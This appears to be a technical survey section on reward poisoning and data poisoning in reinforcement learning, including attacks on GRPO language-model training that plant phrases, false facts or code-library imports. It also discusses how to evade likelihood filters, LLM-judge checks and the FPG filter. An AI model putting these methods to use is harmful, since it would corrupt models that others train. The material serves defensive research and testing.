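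PPO served as a baseline in Miniworld, a simulated 3D room with four coloured boxes. The agent sees small images and earns a reward of 1 for each step it spends beside the correct box. An episode lasts 250 steps, and PPO trained from scratch for 100 episodes on each task. A finished PPO policy doesn't take rewards as input, so any harm from the false rewards must have occurred during training. The table gives the average true reward per episode, again with the attacker controlling 40% of rewards.

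| Learner | Clean rewards | Attacker trained against AT-DPT | Attacker trained against the original transformer | Random false rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 123.5 | 83.5 | 83.8 | 92.9 |
| AT-DPT | 112.7 | 104.8 | 116.8 | 108.6 |

PPO was the better learner with clean rewards but lost about a third of its reward under either trained attacker. Neither attacker had trained against PPO, so one that had might have done more damage. AT-DPT's results vary a good deal between runs, and in the second column the 95% confidence intervals of the two learners barely overlap.

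NPG held up much better in a different task, a small grid where false rewards could differ from true ones by at most 1. Its reward fell only from 242 to 229 under an attacker trained against it. Sasnauskas and colleagues connect this with the NPG theorem for bounded false rewards, and the result is consistent with it. However, the tasks are too different to conclude that NPG is more robust than PPO.

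AT-DPT replaces PPO or NPG with a different kind of learner rather than making them safer. That learner must itself be trained where no adversary can interfere.

### One false reward in a group of answers

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a variant of PPO for training language models. Zhihong Shao and colleagues introduced it in 2024. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, and a program or another model scores each one. GRPO has no value network. It calculates the advantage of answer $i$ from the other scores in its group,

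$$\hat A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)},$$

and applies that one number to every token, or piece of text, in the answer.

A false reward therefore changes the advantage of every answer in the group. Suppose five answers deserve rewards of 1 to 5, with a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1.4. If an attacker changes the worst answer's reward to 100, the mean rises to 22.8 and the standard deviation to 38.6.

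| True reward | Recorded reward | Clean advantage | Corrupted advantage | Using the median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | −1.41 | 2.00 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | −0.71 | −0.54 | −2 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | −0.51 | −1 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.71 | −0.49 | 0 |
| 5 | 5 | 1.41 | −0.46 | 1 |

The best answer now has a negative advantage, and the four honest answers have almost the same advantage. As with normalised advantages in PPO, the outlier's advantage can't exceed a fixed limit, here $\sqrt4=2$.

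The last column shows a more robust estimate, which subtracts the median, divides by the median distance from the median, and clips the result at ±2. The model still learns from the false answer, but it also learns that the fifth answer is better than the second. This estimate doesn't suit pass-or-fail rewards, because if four answers out of five pass, the median distance is zero and the division fails. For those rewards, it's simpler to check the range, since a reward of 100 can't be genuine when the only possible values are 0 and 1.

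### Correct answers with something added

An attacker can poison GRPO without falsifying any reward. *Hail to the Thief* (Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen, 2025) studies decentralised GRPO, in which several computers, or nodes, write answers, exchange them as text, and each train on the whole collection. Every node scores the answers itself. A malicious node sends correct answers that also contain something unwanted. The scoring program gives these answers full marks, and because all tokens in an answer share one advantage, the model learns the unwanted part along with the rest.

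In the maze example, the attacker gives the mouse accurate records of episodes that another mouse ran. The rewards are correct, but the actions didn't come from the current policy.

The main experiments used 1.5-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, with one malicious node in four and 12 answers in each group. Suppose that early in training two of the nine honest answers are correct, along with all three malicious ones. All five correct answers then have an advantage of about +1.2, and three of them contain the addition. Later, when all 12 answers are correct, every advantage is zero, so the rewards provide no training signal for the model to drop the addition.

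Blagoev and colleagues tried four additions, each with five random seeds:

- A fixed phrase at the start of the reasoning appeared in almost all of the honest nodes' answers after about 40 updates.
- The false equation 2 + 2 = 5 reached a success rate of around 90%.
- An instruction to load a code library that the attacker might own appeared in over half of the programs.
- Needlessly long answers more than doubled the length of what the honest models wrote.

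The attack depends on how the nodes divide the work. A very small share of malicious nodes fails if every node contributes some answers to each prompt, but the success rate hardly falls if each node answers its own prompts, because the attacker then controls whole groups. If a share $q$ of a group's answers is correct, each correct answer has an advantage of $\sqrt{(1-q)/q}$, so their combined effect is proportional to $\sqrt{q(1-q)}$. An attacker who controls the whole group therefore does best by making only half of its answers correct, though a share of 0.2 still gives 80% of the maximum effect.

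Blagoev and colleagues decided against removing answers with outlying rewards because the rare answer that earns a high reward early in training is what the model most needs to learn from, and because malicious answers earn the same reward as any other correct answer. A penalty for moving away from the original model was not a sufficient defence.

The first defence checks whether the current model could have written the answer. Each node runs the text through its own copy of the model and rejects it if any token was not among the 50 most likely at that point. This stopped the attacks that used the fixed phrase and the code library, but not the one that used the false equation, probably because "5" is among the 50 most likely tokens after "2 + 2 =". It couldn't stop the long answers because the model itself had written them. The attacker sampled it 80 times and sent the longest answer. The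 check also requires every node to hold the same model.

The second defence asks another language model to judge each answer, and sets the reward to zero if the judge objects. It stopped the phrase and the library completely. The false equation spread for about 50 updates before the models unlearned it, and the long answers got through. The share of answers that each judge accepted shows how much depends on the choice of judge:

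| Judge | False equation | Fixed phrase | Honest answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 billion parameters, reasons first | 1.5% | 3.8% | 75% |
| 14 billion parameters, verdict only | 19% | 86% | 95% |
| 7 billion parameters, reasons first | 7.4% | 38% | 83% |
| 32 billion parameters, reasons first | 1.2% | 37% | 96% |

The judge that caught the most also rejected a quarter of the good answers, which then count as failures in training. The largest judge's output often omitted the phrase, perhaps because it focused on the mathematics. None of the attacks was designed to evade either defence. An attacker could add only likely tokens, or include text that makes the judge accept the answer.

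### Random errors and deliberate ones

Rewards can also be wrong without an attacker. A program that checks answers may reject a correct fraction because of its format, and a judging model may accept a wrong answer that sounds confident. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, treat such errors as random flips of a pass-or-fail reward. A wrong answer passes with probability $\rho_+$, and a correct one fails with probability $\rho_-$. If a share $p$ of the answers is correct, the average recorded reward is

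$$\rho_+ + (1-\rho_+-\rho_-)\,p .$$

With $\rho_+=0.1$ and $\rho_-=0.2$, the expected difference in reward between a correct and a wrong answer shrinks from 1 to 0.7. The update still points in the right direction on average, as it does whenever the two rates sum to less than 1. El Mansouri and colleagues prove that the model improves on its starting point but levels off at a lower success rate than it would with clean rewards. Their analysis includes a penalty for moving away from the original model. Noisier rewards weaken the signal relative to that penalty, so longer training doesn't close the gap.

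Anyone who knows the two rates can undo the bias. Replacing each recorded reward $\tilde r$ with

$$\frac{\tilde r-\rho_+}{1-\rho_+-\rho_-}$$

turns a pass into 1.29 and a fail into −0.14 in this example. A correct answer passes 80% of the time, so its average comes to exactly 1, and a wrong answer's average comes to 0. Correcting the rewards alone would change nothing in ordinary GRPO, however, because subtracting the group mean and dividing by the standard deviation cancels any constant shift and scale. The correction has to enter the policy update, which is where El Mansouri and colleagues apply theirs.

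They estimate the flip rates of an existing reward model from data. Correcting for these rates raised accuracy by up to 6.7 percentage points on mathematics and up to 1.5 on programming, compared with using the reward model uncorrected.

The method assumes that, for a given prompt, the chance that a pass or fail is flipped depends only on whether the answer is correct, but an attacker would choose which results to flip. Suppose 50 of 100 answers are wrong and ten of those are recorded as passes. The share of wrong answers recorded as passes, $\rho_+$, is then 0.2, and the share of correct answers recorded as fails, $\rho_-$, is 0. The correction leaves the reward for a pass at 1 and lowers the reward for a fail from 0 to −0.25, which brings the average for wrong answers back to zero.

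If the ten errors are random, they share no particular feature, and their effects cancel out over many batches. If an attacker instead picked ten answers that load a certain code library, all ten still count as fully correct after the correction, and the model learns to load the library. The estimated error rate is the same in both cases. In the attacks by Blagoev and colleagues, it would be zero, because every reward was right.

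## How are defences tested on continuous-control benchmarks?

FPG's guarantee doesn't cover robots with continuous torque control, so the case for using it on them rests on experiments. Zhang and colleagues published the main experiments in 2021, using a version of TRPO with the SEVER filter built in. The filtered learner did well, but they varied only one parameter of the attack and didn't design the attack to evade the filter.

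### Putting SEVER inside TRPO

TRPO needs the direction $\hat x = F^{-1}\hat g$. A Humanoid policy with two hidden layers of 64 units has about 29,000 parameters, so the matrix $F$ would have over 860 million entries. TRPO implementations avoid building $F$ by using the conjugate gradient method, which starts from a guess for $\hat x$ and improves it by multiplying $F$ by one vector at a time. Each product requires only one pass over the batch.

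The same $\hat x$ is also the least-squares fit of the advantages $\hat A_i$ to the gradient factors $u_i$. Each recorded step therefore pulls on the solution with

$$r_i = u_i\left(u_i^\top \hat x - \hat A_i\right),$$

which is half the gradient of that step's squared error. At the exact solution, the pulls of all the steps cancel. FPG-TRPO applies SEVER's scoring to these pulls. In each of four rounds, it solves for $\hat x$ by conjugate gradient, scores every step by $(r_i^\top v)^2$, where $v$ is the direction in which the pulls vary most, and removes the highest-scoring 0.5% of the original batch. It then solves for $\hat x$ once more and takes the usual TRPO step.

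The line search and the value network also use only the steps that the filter keeps, so one run of the filter protects all three parts of the update. Zhang and colleagues found that removing a fixed share of steps was simpler and worked better in practice than the random cut-off in their proofs.

### The protocol and the results

The attacker flipped the rewards in 1% of episodes. For each learner, Zhang and colleagues tried multipliers of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 and kept the most damaging one. They ran every experiment with three random seeds and plotted the mean and standard deviation. If they tried every multiplier on every task, they trained each learner under attack 126 times.

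On every task, TRPO did worst at a multiplier of 64, where it failed completely. FPG performed as well as TRPO trained without the attack, whether or not FPG itself was attacked. On Humanoid, the hardest task, FPG withstood all seven multipliers, while TRPO can handle only the small ones. In the HalfCheetah demonstration at $m = 100$, FPG learned to run forwards, while TRPO learned to run backwards.

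Running plain TRPO under the same attack is an important control. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues showed that some environments resist reward poisoning even when the learner has no defence, so a defended learner's success in one of them is little evidence that the defence works. Here the undefended learner failed, so the defended learner's success is due to the filter.

### How much of a false episode the filter can remove

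The filter removes 500 steps from each batch, or at most half of a false HalfCheetah episode, which may not be enough. If each clean episode contributes +1 to the expected update, 24 clean episodes add 24 and one flipped episode at $m = 64$ subtracts 64. If the filter removed a random half of the false steps, the other half would still subtract 32, and the update would point the wrong way. To restore the right direction, the removed half must account for more than 40 of the 64. This is plausible, since the filter removes the steps with the strongest pulls first. About three quarters of the batches also contain no false episode.

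Filtering is easier early in Humanoid training, because an untrained agent soon falls and its episodes are short. If each lasts 100 steps, a batch holds 250 episodes, and the filter can remove up to five corrupted ones completely. When each episode independently has a 1% chance of corruption, about 96% of batches contain no more than five corrupted episodes. As the agent learns to stay upright, its episodes become longer, so each corrupted episode takes up more of the batch. The filter can then miss more of the corrupted data with the same settings.

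Even when nobody attacks, the filter discards the most influential 2% of steps. Suppose the mouse goes left in only ten of 1,000 episodes, and its value network still predicts a return of 2 at the junction. Going right then has an advantage of 0, and going left has an advantage of 7. The filter removes about 20 steps, including the ten left turns because they have the most influence, so it discards every record of how the mouse reached the cheese. In most MuJoCo tasks, the robot earns a reward at nearly every step, so these benchmarks are unlikely to reveal this problem.

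### Why moderate corruption may be more dangerous

A simplified model shows why the filter caught more of the false data at larger multipliers. Suppose a batch of 25,000 steps contains 250 false ones, which all pull in the same direction with the same strength. The pulls of the clean steps follow a bell curve around zero, and the filter removes the 500 strongest pulls. The table's units are standard deviations of the clean pulls.

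| Strength of each false pull | Clean steps that pull harder | False steps removed | Shift in the average that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7,850 | 0 | 0.010 |
| 2 | 1,130 | 0 | 0.020 |
| 2.3 | 530 | 0 | 0.023 |
| 3 | 67 | 250 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 250 | 0 |

The filter removes a false pull of 3 but keeps one of 2.3, because more than 500 clean steps pull harder than that. The attacker therefore does best with a pull just below the level at which the filter would start to remove it. The resulting shift of 0.023 is nearly four times the random error of an average over 25,000 independent steps. Steps in the same episode are correlated, so the real ratio would be lower. The shift reverses the update only if the true signal is weaker than 0.023, which is more likely late in training, when the policy has little left to gain.

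A neural network makes the filter easier to evade, because the filter examines only the direction in which the gradients vary most, and clean gradients vary much more in some directions than in others. If the clean gradients have a variance of 1 in one direction, corrupting 1% of the steps to have gradients of 10 in that direction only doubles the variance there. If the clean variance in another direction is above 2, the filter examines that direction instead, and the corrupted steps shift the average gradient by 0.1.

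The reward flip multiplies every reward in an episode by the same number, so the attacker can't choose which direction the episode pushes the policy. At ε = 0.01, small multipliers barely change the expected update, and the filter easily detects the effects of large ones. The experiments therefore don't test attacks of moderate size that all push the policy in one carefully chosen direction.

### Attacks that take the filter into account

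Zhang and colleagues call their attack adaptively tuned because they chose $m$ separately for each learner. In security research, an adaptive attack usually means a stronger one, designed with knowledge of the defence. Their threat model allows such an attack, since the attacker knows the learning algorithm.

An attacker with this knowledge could use decoys. In one HalfCheetah episode, the attacker could put very large false rewards on the first 500 steps and moderate ones on the last 500. Early rewards don't enter the advantages of later steps, so the later steps wouldn't stand out. The filter would use up most of its removals on the first half and leave the steps the attacker wants the learner to use. Nobody seems to have tried this, and it might fail in practice, but one set of training runs would show whether it works.

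An attacker could also adapt VA2C-P, which Sun and colleagues had already published, by adding the filter to its simulation of the learner's update and corrupting only as many episodes as ε allows. The attacker would then search for false rewards that still change the policy after filtering.

Xu and colleagues consider the reward flip too weak because the attacker has to keep corrupting rewards even when the learner does what the attacker wants, which wastes the budget. In their test with $m = 1$, the flip lowered TD3's best return on HalfCheetah from 9,610 to 7,603 and didn't harm SAC on Hopper. But they didn't run their stronger attacks against FPG, so they don't show that FPG would fail a broader test.

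Action evasion would probably be hard for FPG because the filter removes steps after the learner has computed the advantages. With $\gamma = 0.995$ and $\lambda = 0.97$, a false reward changes the advantage estimate 19 steps earlier by about half the reward's size. Suppose 1% of the steps in a batch, 250 in total, carry a penalty and are spaced 100 steps apart. The penalties change the estimates of about 5,000 steps by at least half the size of a penalty, but the filter removes only 500 steps.

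FPG's guarantee does not cover this attack, because every long episode contains some false rewards, which puts ε close to 100%. A practical test should still include it, because a designer told that an attacker can alter 1% of the data may not know whether that means 1% of episodes or 1% of steps.

### A test with 2,328 attackers

Tests of trained policies now use many more attackers. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, studied test-time attacks that slightly alter a trained policy's observations. They trained 2,328 attackers with different settings for each defence on each task, and report that earlier work used 30, 50 and 216.

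The tests used attackers from three families: Robust SARSA (RS), SA-RL and PA-AD. RS trains a network to estimate the value of the victim's actions and uses it to choose harmful changes to the observations. SA-RL and PA-AD use reinforcement learning to train a second policy that attacks the victim. The table shows four of the 24 combinations of defence and task. WocaR-RL is an earlier defence, and the two RaC methods are new defences that treat robustness as a constraint during training.

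| Task and defence | No attack | RS | SA-RL | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, WocaR-RL | 5,666 | 401 | −89 | 51 |
| HalfCheetah, RaC-Radial | 5,903 | 4,681 | 3,728 | 4,510 |
| Walker2d, WocaR-RL | 6,403 | 185 | 257 | 284 |
| Walker2d, RaC-Mono | 4,434 | 2,667 | 3,108 | 1,603 |

No single attack family was always the most harmful. On Walker2d, testing RaC-Mono against SA-RL alone would have produced a score almost twice its worst. WocaR-RL had the highest clean return of the eight defences on that task but the lowest return under attack, so clean performance did not predict robustness.

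Training-time tests could likewise search widely, use several families of attack and report the worst result. They could also give every defence the same network and amount of training, as Andam and colleagues did.

Their treatment of randomness is less suitable. They ran each attack for 1,000 episodes, 50 with each of 20 seeds, but these seeds vary only the evaluation of an already trained policy. They also screened their trained policies, first by clean return and then against 40 RS attackers, and reported the one that did best in the full test. The table therefore shows how robust a defence can be when a designer can pick the best of several training runs, but someone who trains only once needs to know how much those runs differ.

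The averages leave out bad episodes too. Andam and colleagues report the interquartile mean, which discards the highest and lowest quarters of returns, so a robot that fell in one episode out of five could get the same score as one that never fell. They also report standard deviations, which do reflect such failures. On Walker2d, RaC-Radial scored 4,849 under RS with a standard deviation of 2,002.

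### Why a training-time search costs more

A full set of 2,328 attackers took about 1,382 CPU-hours for one defence on one task, or 36 minutes per attacker. For eight defences on three tasks, the total was about 33,000 CPU-hours, not counting screening or training the defended policies.

A training-time attack changes the victim's parameters, so every attack and seed needs a new training run, whereas test-time attacks can all be tried on the same trained victim. In the experiments by Andam and colleagues, training a defended PPO policy for 2 million steps took between 2.2 and 3.2 hours. At 2.5 hours per run, testing one defence on one task against 2,328 training-time attacks would take 5,820 hours with one seed per attack, or 116,400 hours with 20.

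The problem is worse when the attacker learns by trial and error. In SA-RL, the victim is fixed, so the attacker can observe the result of an attack after one episode. A training-time attacker must wait until training ends to see the victim's final policy, and each training run gives only one such result.

A staged search would take less time. A tester could try 200 attacks in runs a tenth of the usual length, which takes 50 hours, and then run the ten strongest at full length with 20 new seeds each, which takes 500 hours. The new seeds matter because an attack can look strong in the first stage by luck. Short runs would miss attacks whose damage builds up slowly, so the tester should also run a few of the apparently weaker attacks at full length.

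For a filter such as FPG's, much of the search for damaging corruptions doesn't need training runs. The tester can save batches from clean training, alter them in many ways, and measure how much each alteration changes the direction of the update after filtering. This would find corruptions that pass the filter and need only one update per alteration, but it wouldn't show how the damage accumulates.

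### What a sound test would report

A test should report the return without an attack for both the defended and the undefended learner, to show how much the defence itself lowers the return. It should include tasks with rare rewards, since a filter can do the most harm there.

When training is under attack, the tester has to calculate the return from the true rewards. Judged by the recorded rewards, the cheetah that ran backwards at $m = 100$ would seem to do slightly better than one that runs forwards.

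The damage may also not show up in return at all. An attacker may want HalfCheetah to run on its head, or Hopper to land harder on its foot, with little loss of reward. Detecting this requires a chosen target policy and a measure of how far the learner's actions are from it, both with and without the attack. The 2021 experiments had no target policy, and running backwards was a by-product of the flipped rewards.

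The report should also state the attacker's budgets, including any that are unlimited. In the 2021 experiments, for instance, each false reward at $m = 64$ differed from the true reward by 65 times the true reward's value. Limits on each step, each episode and the whole run, like those Xu and colleagues set, make attacks much easier to compare.

The number of training seeds matters most when a defence works in some runs and fails in others. If a defence fails in one run out of five, a test with three seeds has a 51% chance of missing the problem. The chance falls to 11% with ten seeds and 1% with 20. Attacks can produce this kind of split. When Xu and colleagues attacked SAC on Hopper with action evasion at 1% of steps, the average best return over ten runs was 2,220, with a spread of 1,134. (They label the spread a variance, but its size suggests a standard deviation.) At 0.5% and 2%, the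 spread was below 170, because nearly all runs survived at the lower budget and nearly all failed at the higher one. Extra seeds are therefore most useful near the budget where a defence begins to fail.

Shared software could make such tests easier to repeat. Gu, Shi and colleagues (2025) write in *Robust Gymnasium* that researchers often evaluate robust methods in one-off environments, which may be narrow or fit the proposed method too closely. Their benchmark has over sixty tasks and can disturb observed states, rewards, actions and the environment itself. Disturbances can be random or adversarial, and can occur at every step, once per episode or at other intervals. One adversary is a language model that reads the current state and reward and outputs a false state.

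The reward disturbances are the most relevant here because a false reward affects an ordinary policy only while it is learning. But Gu and colleagues define the learner's goal as a high return, so a tester would have to add a target policy and a measure of distance from it. The tester also has to choose the adversary. Random noise is the easiest to run but would be a weak test.

### Larger networks and PPO

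FPG's filter needs more memory as the policy network grows. To find the direction of greatest variation, it uses a matrix with one row per time step and one column per parameter. For the Humanoid policy with 29,000 parameters, a batch of 25,000 steps gives about 730 million numbers, or 2.9 gigabytes at four bytes each. A policy with 10 million parameters would need a terabyte for the same batch. Zhang and colleagues list a more efficient filter as an open problem.

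The learner could avoid storing the matrix by finding the direction through repeated multiplication, much as conjugate gradient avoids storing $F$. This would use less memory but take longer, because each multiplication would need further passes over the batch in all four rounds.

Zhang and colleagues also left open whether a similar filter would work with PPO. No later published work seems to test FPG, either with PPO or against stronger attacks on TRPO. This gap matters because later work on poisoning, including the backdoor attacks SleeperNets and Daze, usually targets PPO.

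PPO has no conjugate-gradient step in which to put the filter. It makes several passes over small parts of the batch, and the gradients change after every update. The filter could run once, before the first pass, and score each step's initial gradient $u_i\hat A_i$. But unlike the pull $r_i$, this gradient still includes the part of the advantage that the fit explains, so true steps with large advantages would look more suspicious than they do in FPG-TRPO.

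The filter would also have to run before PPO normalises the advantages. If it ran afterwards, removing a false step would leave the clean advantages compressed and shifted, as in the mouse's corrupted batch.
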